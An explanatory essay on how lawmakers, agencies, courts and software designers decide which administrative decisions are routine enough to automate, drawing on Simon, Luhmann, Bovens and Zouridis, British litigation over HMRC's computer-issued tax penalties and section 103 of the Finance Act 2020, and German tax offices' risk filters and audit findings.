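# Who decides which decisions are routine enough to hand to machines

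## What makes a decision routine, and who can say so

Automated decision-making is the use of software to decide, or help decide, what happens to a person or firm, such as how much tax they owe, whether they get a benefit, or whether a court orders them to pay a debt. Tax offices and pension insurers were already doing this with mainframe computers in the 1960s, and organisations now use AI systems for some of the same work. Somebody first has to settle which decisions are routine, meaning that a lawmaker or organisation treats them as needing no individual human judgement. Calling a decision routine is partly a description of the case and partly a choice about how to handle it, so it matters who makes that choice.

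British tax law has an example of each kind of decision. *Schedule 55 Penalty for failure to make returns etc*, part of the Finance Act 2009, imposes a £100 penalty on a person who misses the filing date for an income tax return. Applying the rule requires only the return's due date and the date it arrived, if it did, so a clerk or a short computer program could do it. The amount of tax at stake is irrelevant. In a 2019 tribunal case on BAILII, a free online library of judgments, the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), argued that the penalty follows from lateness alone, even for someone who is due a refund.

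Now suppose the taxpayer spent the week of the deadline in hospital. Under the same schedule, nobody with a "reasonable excuse" has to pay the penalty, and HMRC may separately reduce a penalty if they "think it right because of special circumstances". HMRC's guidance, which ACCA's *reasonable excuse* reproduces for accountants, lists an unexpected hospital stay as an example, but only if it prevented the person from dealing with their tax affairs. Whether the excuse holds depends on how ill they were and whether they sent the return without unreasonable delay once they recovered. Under case law, the answer depends on the facts and circumstances of each case, according to Taxation's *The price of late-filed returns and failure to pay tax on time* (2015). Which?'s *What happens if you miss the 2024-25 self-assessment deadline?* advises readers to collect medical records and hospital letters,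 because HMRC decides mainly on such evidence. Some excuses are arguable even when everyone agrees on what happened. For example, HMRC at one point disconnected callers to its helpline and texted them a link to online guidance instead. LITRG's *Late tax return penalties*, written for people on low incomes, treats this as a possible excuse but warns that HMRC may not accept it.

Deciding whether to forgive a late-filing penalty, unlike imposing one, involves discretion, which is the legal freedom to choose between outcomes or to judge whether a vague condition holds. The power to reduce a penalty in special circumstances is a freedom to choose, and "reasonable excuse" is a vague condition. A case type is a class of cases that an organisation handles under one procedure. Late-filing penalties are one case type, and appeals against them are another. An organisation can handle a case type with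 full automation, where no person looks at the individual case before the decision takes effect, or with decision support, where a machine prepares or recommends a decision and a person formally makes it. The boundary separates the cases a machine may decide from those that need a person.

### Procedures, rules and designers

The best-known way of describing the difference comes from Herbert Simon, the American economist and AI pioneer. Simon (1960), in *The New Science of Management Decision*, separated programmed from non-programmed decisions. A decision is programmed when it recurs often enough for an organisation to have worked out a definite procedure, so that nobody has to think it through afresh. Non-programmed decisions are new, badly structured and usually important, and people meet them with judgement and general problem-solving. Simon treated the two as ends of a scale, and expected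 computers to move along it. (The management scholar Henry Mintzberg began to question Simon's view of intuition when he reviewed the book, in *Review of the "New Science of Management Decision"* (1977).)

On Simon's definition, whether a decision is routine depends largely on whether somebody has written a procedure for it. Even a decision about illness can be routine, as when an employer uses a sick-pay table to turn days of absence into a payment without any judgement. But having a procedure does not show that the procedure is good, and Simon's definition gives little help in assessing that.

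Niklas Luhmann, a German sociologist and former administrative official, looked at the rules themselves. His *Recht und Automation in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* ("Law and automation in public administration", 1966) has a chapter on conditional programming, in which a rule has the form "if these facts, then this consequence". The alternative is a rule that sets a goal and leaves the official to find the means. In a lecture that year, reprinted in his *Reform und Beratung* (2020), he gave road building and nature conservation as examples of such goals, which leave very wide discretion. He told his audience that a computer can take any decision that people can break down into a chain of simple if-then steps, whether or not the steps involve arithmetic.

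The distinction is useful, but the grammar of a rule can mislead. "If there is a reasonable excuse, there is no penalty" has an if-then form, but the difficulty is in deciding whether an excuse is reasonable.

Luhmann also saw that the boundary often depends on cost. He gave the example of paying German civil servants. Someone records when the official was born and entered the service, works out a seniority date from this, calculates the salary, and orders the payment. Machines of the 1960s could in principle have done all of this. But the seniority calculation came up rarely and needed rather complicated information, so people kept doing it, while the computer calculated the monthly pay. The threshold moves with wages and the price of machines, and Luhmann noted that in 1966 it differed between the United States and Germany. He also claimed that where a machine is clearly cheaper, politics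 has nothing left to decide. That is hard to reconcile with his remark, in the same lecture, that a cost calculation cannot capture all the consequences of automating.

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, asked who holds discretion once software decides individual cases. They started with the street-level bureaucrat, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for an official who deals directly with the public and has substantial discretion over what to grant or impose. Dutch student grant officials, for example, once estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They decided that a girl needed less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could also pay for university.

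Computers arrived in the mid-1960s and took over more and more of the work. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. Although nominally decision support, the system was close to fully automated. A new Student Finance Act in 1986 removed even that step, so that a computer decided from the form and a person looked at the application only if the student objected.

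Bovens and Zouridis call the last stage of this automation a system-level bureaucracy, in which no person takes part in individual cases. Discretion had passed to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT specialists, who had to choose a meaning in code for every vague term in the statute. They could choose wrongly, and an administrative court rejected their translation of the rules on students' travel expenses. In his book, Luhmann makes the general point that simplifying a single step complicates the system around it.

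There is a good case for this shift. An official's dislike of students with cars no longer affects decisions. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, in which the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems fully supported them. Most of the errors came where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too much, which led Bovens and Zouridis to suggest that the half-automated office may be the worst of the three arrangements. They feared that the fully automated office would be rigid, since a program that takes no account of circumstances can also be arbitrary.

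### How a hard case becomes an easy one

An organisation can make a case simple by leaving facts out. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a hand-written rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. Anyone can read and understand the rule, but it may still discriminate against women who were on maternity leave, because the program counts the months and ignores the reason for them.

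A legislature can get the same result openly by rewriting the rule so that the awkward facts no longer matter in law. Until 1990 a Dutch speeding offence was a criminal matter. A police officer could let the driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. The driver's reason for speeding could affect the outcome at any stage. The Netherlands then moved these offences into administrative law, with a fixed fine for a given excess over the limit, whatever the circumstances. Cameras record the number plate, police staff enter the data, and a central collection agency's computers produce the fine. Under the old system, a driver who could show convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing might get a reduction. Bovens and Zouridis report that the new law no longer allowed such reductions.

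The remaining method, review on request, leaves the hard facts to an appeal. An official looks at the case only after the decision, and only if the affected person objects. Dutch drivers, for example, can appeal to the public prosecutor. The £100 penalty works in much the same way. According to the official notes in *Section 106 and Schedule 55* (2009), "no penalty can be charged" where there is a reasonable excuse. In the tribunal, however, HMRC argued that it need only show that it issued the penalty correctly, after which the taxpayer has to prove the excuse. So the hospital patient, who may owe nothing, has to object first. Few Dutch drivers appealed, but the number of appeals does not show whether this was because most fines were right or because paying was less trouble than objecting.

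*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) gives two reasons for leaving officials some discretion. The first, taken from Lipsky and Simon, is that nobody can write instructions for the full variety of cases an office will meet. The second, from the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, is that officials with different moral dispositions correct one another, which makes an administration more stable. The first reason gets weaker as machines become able to handle a wider range of cases. Luhmann anticipated this in a passage quoted in *Luhmann, on Algorithms, in 1966* (2023), where he says that whenever the defenders of human decision-makers state their reasons precisely, they supply the basis for a new program. If HMRC could say exactly which hospital stays excuse a late return, it could automate the excuse as well. Zacka's argument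 does not weaken in this way, because replacing many officials with one very capable system would lose more of the differences between them.

The boundary can also move without anyone arguing about it. Luhmann described automation as starting harmlessly with small calculations and spreading very fast towards the core of administrative decisions. He compared this to road deaths. The Chancellor would refuse to have 12,000 to 14,000 people executed each year so that the rest could drive, yet that many died on the roads because the question never came up as a decision. Boundary drift, the movement of the line over time through new law, changed settings or habit, can be hard to undo. Luhmann noticed that staff at German pension insurers could no longer do the calculations without the machines. Thirty-six years later, Bovens and Zouridis found that Dutch politicians had approved the regulatory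 changes and computer spending for student grants and traffic fines, but had never explicitly debated whether the transformation was desirable.

### Who draws the line, and by what test

Legislatures draw the line between routine decisions and others when they write a fixed fine into law or permit an authority to decide by computer. Agencies draw it when they choose which cases their staff will still see, and courts draw it when somebody challenges a decision. Software designers draw it whenever they give a vague term a definite meaning in code. The parties to a dispute can draw it by agreeing to a simplified procedure or to a machine's decision. The user of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions in software or on the web, draws it by choosing which actions need approval.

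These people overlap, and formal authority is a poor guide to who made the choice. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, note that a minister or senior manager still has to approve what the engineers propose. At the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, though, a small group of developers, housed apart from the main organisation, thought up the new applications and took them to management. The Dutch child benefit office decided 77% of applications by computer in 2014. Officials decided the rest, partly because of possible fraud and partly because of births abroad and other international elements. Often the data on these international elements were not in digital form, or putting the law into code was too complicated or expensive. A foreign birth certificate was hard for the computer to handle, even though it need not raise any difficult question of judgement.

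Four tests recur when somebody has to justify the line:

- Under a money limit, a case is routine if the sum is small enough, as with Estonia's automated payment orders.
- Under a no-discretion test, which German administrative law uses, a machine may decide only where the law leaves the official nothing to choose or weigh.
- Under a risk test, software known as a risk filter sorts each incoming case into automatic handling or review by an official.
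- Under a likeness test, someone makes a standardisation claim, the assertion that cases of one type are alike enough for one fixed rule to decide them all.

The tests can give opposite results for the same person. The hospital patient's £100 is trivial, so a money limit would send the appeal to the machine, while a no-discretion test would keep it with an official. A risk filter also depends on whose risk its designers had in mind. Zouridis and colleagues report that about 90% of the 11 million Dutch income tax returns each year are decided with full automation, and that fraud-risk rules pick out the rest for an official. Such rules flag taxpayers who may be paying too little. Someone who has missed a deduction and is paying too much would presumably pass through.

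## British tax notices: a computer practice made lawful after the fact

HMRC used computers to send tax notices and penalties for many years before Parliament expressly allowed it. The £100 penalty for filing a return late depends on one of these notices, because a person has no duty to file until HMRC gives them notice to do so. Both sides accepted this in *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), the Court of Appeal case that settled much of the dispute over the notices. Under section 8 of the Taxes Management Act 1970, the notice must come from "an officer of the Board", meaning a member of staff appointed to exercise the tax authority's powers.

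Other powers in the 1970 Act also belonged to officers. Section 100 allows an authorised officer to impose a penalty at whatever amount "in his opinion, is correct or appropriate". But under section 113, once an officer had decided to assess someone and had settled everything needed to fix the amount, he could leave the rest of the procedure to a colleague using a computer.

HMRC's practice went beyond that boundary, and for some time no court stopped it. Keith Gordon, a tax barrister who later represented Marano, recalls in *An officer and an automaton* (2020) several cases in which HMRC withdrew automated penalties before a tribunal could rule on them. According to Mazars' *Company tax return late filing penalty*, the Court of Appeal had "considerable doubts" in 2016 that programming a computer to send out penalty notices met the legal requirements for notifying people, but it did not need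 to decide the point.

### "Flesh and blood"

HMRC's first public defeat came in 2017. Taxation's *Computer is not a person* (2017) reports that Khan Properties filed its tax return on 16 May, after the 31 March deadline. The penalty notice came from "HMRC CT Services Corporation Tax Services HMRC UK" and named nobody. An extract from HMRC's computer manual, which HMRC submitted to the tribunal, showed that the system issued penalties automatically. The First-tier Tribunal, where tax appeals start, held that section 100 requires a "flesh and blood" officer to decide on the penalty, although a computer may then carry out the officer's instructions. In a similar case, described in RPC's *Expion*, HMRC wrote that it could not name a person because its computers had issued the penalties.

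The judge in Khan Properties, Richard Thomas, limited the ruling to the kind of company penalty before him and said nobody should apply it to Schedule 55, which contains the £100 penalty. Nigel Rogers, who was appealing against late-filing penalties without a lawyer, still told the tribunal that, under a recent ruling, penalties "should only be valid if issued by Humans". In 2018 the tribunal allowed his appeal and that of another taxpayer, Craig Shaw, but on the different ground that HMRC had not shown that a named officer gave them notice to file. The judge had noticed that the standard letter used "we" where an individual officer might have written "I".

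HMRC appealed. In *Rogers and Shaw* (2019), the Upper Tribunal held that a notice need not name an officer, but that an officer must have authorised it. A police constable who told someone to file a tax return would not be making a lawful request under section 8. The Upper Tribunal also found that the lower tribunal had been unfair to HMRC by deciding the cases on a point that neither taxpayer had properly raised and that HMRC had no chance to answer. The Upper Tribunal therefore let HMRC explain how its system worked.

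Four HMRC officers described the process in witness statements. One team of officers writes and updates the criteria for who must file a return, and computers scan HMRC's database for people who meet them. Officers then check a sample of 200 cases by hand. HMRC sends the digital notices itself, and a contractor, Communisis, posts the paper ones. The judges found this sufficient because once officers had chosen the criteria, they could leave the rest to administrative staff, contractors and computers.

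Under the ruling, the human decision did not require anyone at HMRC to have looked at Rogers's or Shaw's circumstances. The people who checked the 200 cases were only making sure the computer had applied the criteria correctly. In effect, the tribunal accepted the system-level bureaucracy that Bovens and Zouridis described. That seems reasonable for a notice that only asks someone to fill in a form. It is harder to accept for a penalty under section 100, where an officer has to form an opinion about the right amount.

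HMRC had won, but it still had to prove an officer's involvement whenever a taxpayer disputed it. Gordon pointed out that evidence from one case does not count in another, so other taxpayers could make HMRC prove the whole process again.

### The announcement of October 2019

On 31 October 2019, eighteen days before the Upper Tribunal hearing began, Jesse Norman, the Treasury minister in charge of the change, told Parliament in a written statement that legislation would put the lawfulness of HMRC's automated notices "beyond doubt", for the past as well as the future (Norman 2019). He said the legislation had to cover the past because court challenges put at risk very large sums of tax and penalties that people had already paid.

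On the same day, HMRC's *Automated Decisions* (2019) explained the tax authority's practice. HMRC used automation for "routine tasks" such as giving notices, where individual decisions would be "impractical, resource intensive, or simply unnecessary" given the legislation or published guidance. An individual decision is unnecessary if the rules already settle the answer, which is close to a no-discretion test. Impracticality and expense depend instead on how many cases there are and what staff cost, and could apply just as well to a very difficult decision that HMRC had to make a million times a year.

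HMRC's *Income Tax automation challenges* (2020) gave a second official description, that computers can carry out routine tasks using taxpayer data and "parameters set by HMRC". This resembles Simon's programmed decision, and here HMRC both writes the procedure and gets to call the task routine.

The October note listed the functions the new law would cover. Most were narrow, such as giving notice to file or correcting a return. But the list also included section 100, under which the size of a penalty depends on an officer's opinion. Lawyers at Travers Smith wrote in September 2020 that, as far as they knew, HMRC was using computers only for fixed penalties, not discretionary ones. If so, the proposed law went further than the practice it was supposed to confirm.

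Tax professionals disliked the government's description of the measure as a "technical clarification". Tax Journal's *Retrospective law change on automated processes* replied that the government was changing the law retrospectively. *Ensuring HMRC's automated processes are valid*, from the Scottish accountants' body ICAS, called the measure an "unsatisfactory sticking plaster" on an Act that needed rewriting. Tax Journal's *HMRC to put beyond doubt legality of automated notices* quotes Gordon, who wished that taxpayers too had a "magic wand" for when they had failed to comply with the law.

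### Section 103

*Finance Act 2020, Section 103* (2020) became law on 22 July 2020. It allows HMRC, as an organisation, to do anything an officer can do under tax legislation, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". This has the same legal effect as if an officer had done it, even where the older law required a particular kind of officer.

HMRC's October note had proposed a closed list, but the section introduces its six examples, which include notices to file, penalties and tax assessments, with the words "among other things". It does not contain the word "routine", a money limit or an exception for decisions that involve discretion. HMRC had justified the change by describing repetitive tasks, but Parliament gave it a power covering every function of a tax officer. The US Congress has instead extended a list of errors that the tax agency may correct by a summary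 procedure.

Travers Smith's lawyers were fairly comfortable with automated fixed penalties. They worried more about assessments under section 30A, which are among the six examples but were not on the October list. Whether HMRC may still assess an old tax year can depend on whether the taxpayer was careless, which may in turn depend on what their adviser told them. HMRC does not have to consult anyone before automating another function.

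Subsection (5) treats section 103 as always having been in force, except for taxpayers who had already won. The exception applies only if a court or tribunal had decided before 11 March 2020 that an act was of no effect because an officer had not done it, and the order had not been overturned by the beginning of that day. HMRC's note had proposed an earlier cut-off, 31 October 2019. Taxpayers still waiting for a decision lost the argument, even if their facts were much the same as those of someone who had won. Travers Smith called this "draconian", but thought the practical effect might be limited after Rogers and Shaw.

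MPs had debated the clause in committee on 18 June 2020. According to the transcript in TheyWorkForYou's *HMRC* (2020), Norman said it would protect over £100 billion of tax revenue already collected. Wes Streeting, for the opposition, supported the clause and thought it "patently absurd" that HMRC should end up in court just because its notices were automated, but he wanted people to be able to appeal to human judgement. Alison Thewliss of the Scottish National Party said the Institute for Fiscal Studies' Tax Law Review Committee wanted a promise that HMRC would consult and discuss safeguards before automating officers' discretionary decisions, especially about penalties.

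Norman replied that a society under the rule of law wants "as little discretion as possible". This missed Thewliss's point. Section 103 leaves all the discretion in tax law in place, and on its face lets HMRC use a computer to exercise it. Norman did recognise a difference between carrying out a decision automatically and having the capacity to make one, but the clause that the committee then approved makes no such distinction.

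### Marano's £574,422

Peter Marano's appeal showed how much could depend on the new section. On or after 6 April 2013, HMRC sent him a notice to file a tax return, and he missed the deadline of 31 January 2014. HMRC issued a £100 penalty on 18 February and further penalties that August and in March 2015. He sent in a return in 2017, too late for HMRC to accept it as one, but HMRC used the information to assess his tax at £5,744,219. Six days later, on 14 March, it issued two penalties of 5% of the tax, one for being six months late and one for being twelve months late. Each was £287,211, for a total of £574,422.

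Marano had already paid the tax. The Upper Tribunal's *Marano v Revenue and Customs Commissioners* (2023) records that the tax arose from a capital gain, that his accountants had told HMRC about the gain, and that he had paid voluntarily during the 2012–13 tax year. The tribunal held that this did not change the penalty calculation, because Schedule 55 bases the percentage on the tax a return would have shown, whether or not the person has paid it.

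Calculating a penalty of more than half a million pounds required no more discretion than calculating the £100 one, and there was no money limit to separate them. Deciding whether to reduce the penalty for special circumstances did require discretion. The Upper Tribunal found that the lower tribunal should have considered the early payment, the early disclosure and the size of the penalty, and sent the question of a reduction to a new panel. This review took place on request, more than six years after the computer had issued the penalties.

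Marano also demanded proof that an officer had authorised the notice to file and the penalties. For the notice, HMRC produced a microfiche record with his name, address and taxpayer number, and a record from its self-assessment system. For the penalties, it produced a similar microfiche and a screenshot. Its witness said the two large penalties were "raised automatically". None of this showed how any officer had been involved.

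The First-tier Tribunal had nevertheless inferred that HMRC staff must have designed and authorised the programs. HMRC's representative argued that otherwise somebody must have hacked the computer, or it must have been writing its own programs. The Upper Tribunal thought there were more ordinary possibilities, such as a consultant writing the program without authority to choose the criteria, or an outside company running the whole system. The judges knew from Rogers and Shaw that HMRC outsourced some of this work, but they could not use the better evidence from that case because each appeal has to rest on its own evidence.

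The judges said that under the old law they would have disagreed with the lower tribunal and found that HMRC had not proved its case. But section 103 had come into force three months after the lower tribunal's decision, and it applied retrospectively. HMRC now had to prove only "that the notice was its notice". HMRC's own barrister had suggested a stricter test, under which HMRC should still show that the computer ran on its instructions. The judges observed that Marano would win under that test, because nobody had produced evidence of that either.

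In July 2024 the Court of Appeal agreed that HMRC no longer had to prove an officer's involvement. The other two judges agreed with Lady Justice Asplin, who relied mainly on the section's broad wording. She also pointed to the exception for taxpayers who had already won, which Parliament would have had no reason to include if HMRC still had to prove an officer's involvement in every later case.

### Whether anything changed for taxpayers

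HMRC said in an October 2019 note that "nothing will change for taxpayers". This was partly true. HMRC kept using computers as before, and the penalties stayed the same. Taxpayers can still claim a reasonable excuse, deny that a notice is genuine or argue that it is invalid for some other reason. It would also be odd to cancel a penalty for filing years late because HMRC had failed to call the right witness.

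But Marano shows that the law did change. Before section 103 he would have won the point, because HMRC had a chance to prove that an officer was involved and did not do so. After section 103 he lost it. HMRC's March 2020 note put the effect on the public finances at nil, but three months later Norman told MPs that over £100 billion was at stake. Both can be true only if the notices were valid all along, which was the question being litigated.

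It is less clear how much protection taxpayers lost. Streeting quoted two lawyers at Pinsent Masons, the firm that had acted unpaid for Rogers and Shaw, who called a human decision to use HMRC's powers "an important safeguard". For notices to file, though, the ruling in Rogers and Shaw had already reduced that decision to choosing criteria. Taxpayers already had no officer who would look at their case, so they did not lose that protection.

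Taxpayers lost a way to make HMRC explain itself. The criteria team, the 200-case sample and the contractor appear in a public judgment because taxpayers could demand proof of authority. In an ordinary penalty appeal, HMRC no longer needs to produce such evidence. Its barrister told the Upper Tribunal that a human still has to be involved somewhere, but that section 103 "does away with the need to prove that a human was involved". It is hard to see how a taxpayer could enforce that requirement. VAT law had moved in a similar direction. In *MJL Contracts Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2023), the Upper Tribunal held that a VAT assessment does not require an officer to have considered the amount.

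### Artificial intelligence

While explaining who "HMRC" refers to in the new law, Asplin noted that both sides agreed HMRC has no computers "which make decisions themselves", then wrote: "Section 103 is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence." The appeal did not depend on this point, and the court did not define artificial intelligence. It also said it was not deciding whether section 103 would allow a process with no human involvement.

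Tax advisers have read the section in opposite ways. Travers Smith's lawyers wrote in 2020 that it let HMRC use artificial intelligence. After the judgment, Whiscombe (2024) concluded in *Q&A* that decision-making by AI would need a further change in the law. The remark supports Whiscombe, but the section's wording is as broad as it was in 2020. Ropes & Gray's *When tax meets automation*, from August 2025, still described what the law allows as an open question, with tribunals and courts continuing to test the implications.

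Whether Asplin's remark applies depends on what counts as a computer making decisions itself. In Rogers and Shaw, officers chose the criteria and the computer searched for people who met them. If a model learns from past cases which taxpayers to penalise, officers choose the data and the aim, but perhaps nobody chooses the criteria. On that view, the model makes decisions itself and the remark counts against it. But a taxpayer could object on this ground only after finding out about the model, and HMRC can now defend a notice without saying how its system selected anyone.

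Thomas Elsbury, an adviser who runs a business dealing with tax claims, had noticed American spellings, odd formatting and generic answers in HMRC's letters about tax relief for research and development, according to the accountancy firm Crowe. On 14 December 2023 he made a freedom of information request asking whether HMRC's compliance team for those claims used large language models such as ChatGPT, according to the First-tier Tribunal's decision in *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025). Azets' *HMRC now required to disclose whether AI was used* reports that HMRC at first acknowledged holding relevant information but refused to release it, and later would neither confirm nor deny that it held any. HMRC argued that an answer could help fraudulent claimants. The Information Commissioner, who oversees freedom of information requests, sided with HMRC in November 2024.

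The tribunal overturned that decision in August 2025. Crowe reports that Judge Alexandra Marks found Elsbury's arguments "compelling", including the argument that secrecy about AI undermines trust and could deter honest claims. Craggs (2025), in *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*, gives HMRC's deadline as 18 September 2025. The order was narrower than that title suggests. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI freedom of information ruling sends warning to HMRC*, HMRC had to confirm whether it held the information, then supply it or give grounds for refusing. Azets, an accountancy firm, took HMRC's response to mean that HMRC's AI plans included the research and development team, but found no details about limits on caseworkers' informal use of AI tools.

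An officer who sends a letter drafted by a chatbot is only using decision support, so neither section 103 nor Asplin's remark would obviously apply. Tax Adviser has published a proposal for an HMRC AI charter that would give taxpayers rights they could enforce in court. The article quotes the minutes of a Professional Standards Committee, whose members thought that HMRC was "a long way" from using AI as the proposal describes, but that it was important to start considering protections. The article calls for protections to be in place before HMRC automates such decisions.

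## German income tax: software that picks the cases no official sees

German tax offices, like HMRC, were deciding cases by computer before the legislature expressly allowed it. By early 2012 every German state used software to settle some employees' income tax without an official reading the return. An act of July 2016, in force since 2017, permits this with conditions. German law has two tests for which decisions a computer may take, while Britain's section 103 has none. There are two because tax offices work under a different procedural code from most other authorities.

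### Two legal tests

Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedures Act (VwVfG), most federal authorities may fully automate a decision only if a specific legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". A margin of appreciation is room to judge whether a vague condition holds, with only limited review by a court. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, explain that the section lets the legislature, not the authority, choose which procedures are suitable. The few examples so far include broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration.

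A decision can pass the no-discretion test and still be hard to program. A condition such as "prevailing public interest" can be too complex for an algorithm even when it has one correct answer in law, which a court may review in full. Conversely, when a statute gives an official a choice but the facts leave only one lawful outcome, automation may be lawful.

Seven states have copied section 35a for their own authorities. Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 left out that section's restrictions. Bavarian authorities must instead check their decision-making algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and must offer people advice and hearings by non-digital means.

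The test for tax, in section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, is looser than the one in section 35a. A tax office may fully automate an assessment unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. The provision covers only tax assessments and closely related decisions, but it does not mention discretion. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that such wording can accommodate technical progress. It also means that improving the software or changing its settings can alter which cases officials handle, without a vote in parliament.

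The legal test is whether there is a reason for an official to handle a return. Taxpayers can supply one by writing in a designated field on the return, but otherwise it usually comes from a risk filter. In 2026, Baden-Württemberg's finance ministry wrote that no official had handled certain returns because the filter had found no reason for one to do so. In practice, the people who design the filter therefore decide what the legal test means. Bovens and Zouridis saw discretion over Dutch student grants move to system designers in the same way.

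### One return through the filter

An employee might claim the cost of commuting and of a second home near work. The Bundesrechnungshof's *Bericht nach § 99 der Bundeshaushaltsordnung über den Vollzug der Steuergesetze* (2012), a report by the federal audit office, describes the steps her return would go through. The figures first have to be in electronic form, so if she does not file through ELSTER, the tax administration's online system, staff scan them or type them in. The software can then compare them with data from other sources, such as her employer's wage certificate.

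The software then applies rules and cut-offs. Most are money limits, set either as a fixed sum or as a change from last year's figure. Other rules flag contradictions, such as a taxpayer who claims a home office but reports as many trips to work as someone without one. Some first-time claims go to an official automatically, and others only above a certain sum.

When the software flags a return, the official checks only the item that caused the flag, under the procedure that the federal government and the states agreed on. The following year, the software treats the resulting figure as checked and compares the new claim with it.

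An official may see a return even without a flag. Some claims come up for a periodic check, for instance every four years. The software picks 2% of returns at random for a full examination. An official can also pull a case that looks doubtful. If none of this happens, the computer sends the employee a binding assessment of a return that nobody at the tax office has read.

Since 2017, section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code has required several of these steps. The filter must select enough cases at random for officials to examine in full. Officials must check the items it flags and be able to choose further cases themselves. The tax authorities must regularly review whether the system achieves its purpose.

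The same subsection forbids publishing details of the filter if this could endanger equal and lawful taxation. For example, if people knew that the software ignored claims below €300, they could all claim €299. But secrecy also keeps a taxpayer from finding out why an official questioned her return and not her neighbour's.

The states' finance ministries set the details, including the cut-offs, in agreement with the federal Finance Ministry. Joint working groups handle much of this work. According to *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by Rhineland-Palatinate's audit office, the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, these groups decide when to adjust a rule or cover a risk that the filter has missed. Officials therefore decide in private which returns may pass, within safeguards prescribed by the legislature.

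### The minister's 18%

In Baden-Württemberg, the automation rate for income tax, meaning the share of all cases decided with full automation, was 12.61% in 2022, 12.88% in 2023 and 15.93% in 2024, according to the Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024*. If the rate applies to all the income tax cases the ministry counted, software decided about 520,000 cases without an official in 2022 and about 747,000 in 2024. The rate reached 18% in 2025, far below the roughly 90% that Zouridis and colleagues reported for the Netherlands.

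Berlin's rate started lower and has risen higher. *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* (2025), a reply from the city's finance department, the Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen, to a member of Berlin's parliament, puts the rate at 4.35% in 2016 and 25.34% in 2024. The 2024 rate varied by district office, from 19.78% in Zehlendorf to 32.92% in Marzahn-Hellersdorf. All the offices introduce new software at about the same time, so the gap probably has more to do with the taxpayers than with the technology. A high rate can come from simple returns, generous cut-offs or a good filter, and the percentage alone does not show which. A module for analysing the rate was available, but Berlin had not installed it because it lacked staff and had more urgent work.

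In Baden-Württemberg, the automation rate led to a dispute about artificial intelligence. In *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2026), opposition Social Democrats quoted the finance minister, Danyal Bayaz, as saying at a university event on 17 November 2025 that AI systems already processed 18% of income tax returns. The ministry's reply, dated 15 January 2026 and included in the same document, was that the 18% was the automation rate for 2025 and involved no AI. It said tax offices used AI only for research, managing knowledge, and summarising or translating public information.

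This corrected the mistake about the technology, but the Social Democrats had also asked whether taxpayers could refuse automated processing or get a person to intervene. The ministry replied that the law does not provide for consent, that general notices on the tax offices' websites inform taxpayers, and that rights such as the right to object remain intact. It also said that the AI systems did not take fully automated decisions with legal effect. However, the conventional filter had sent 18% of cases to that kind of decision, and a taxpayer whose deduction is missing has the same problem whether the software uses machine learning or a list of cut-offs.

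Tax authorities may still add AI to the process. A draft federal tax bill of 19 May 2026, published by Table.Briefings (2026), lists their use of AI among its subjects, under section 29c of the Fiscal Code. Baden-Württemberg's ministry had named that section and Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation among the legal bases for its existing filter.

The ministry's summary for 2024 sets no target for the automation rate. It lists the rate alongside the share of returns filed electronically and the average processing time, which fell from 62 days in 2022 to 50 in 2024, but it gives no error rate. Politicians can still treat the automation rate as a goal. Sebastian Schlüsselburg, the Social Democrat who requested Berlin's figures, asked how far new tax laws had reduced the "intended" degree of automation. The city replied that it did not measure this.

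Tax offices have had numerical targets before. The federal Finance Ministry agreed on goals for 2011 with three states, and the Bundesrechnungshof, the federal audit office, found that every goal measured quantity, such as processing times or the share of cases completed. The ministry replied that suitable processing times were a quality goal. The auditors disagreed because a fast assessment can still be wrong.

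### What auditors found

Audit offices can compare the filter's choices with the underlying files. For its 2012 report, the Bundesrechnungshof examined employees' claims for work-related expenses in returns for 2009 at seven tax offices. It called a claim implausible if the stated facts did not support the deduction, or were obviously contradictory, unclear or incomplete. It checked commuting distances with a route planner.

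| Expense | Claims the filter did not flag | Implausible among unflagged claims | Handled wrongly by officials among flagged claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuting | 76% | 52% | 60% |
| Work equipment and other expenses | 85% | 60% | 68% |
| Second home near work | 21% | 100% | 39% |
| Meals while working away | 43% | 34% | 36% |

The filter compared only numbers and could not process taxpayers' written descriptions of their expenses. Someone who entered car insurance as a work expense could therefore get the deduction if the sum was small enough. The auditors observed that the cut-offs worked like statutory flat-rate allowances. This is a serious objection because a real allowance goes to everyone who qualifies, including people too honest or too badly informed to make a doubtful claim.

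Some errors went against the taxpayer. One person had sent in receipts for a second home but left it off the return, and the software did not flag the omission. Overall, tax offices allowed too little in deductions on the unflagged second-home claims.

The last column of the table gives reason to doubt that officials would have done better, but it doesn't show that they did worse than the software, since flagged claims tended to be larger and were probably harder. For commuting, the average doubtful amount was €630 in the claims officials handled wrongly and €333 in the implausible ones the filter let through. To that extent, the filter directed officials to the claims where more money was at stake.

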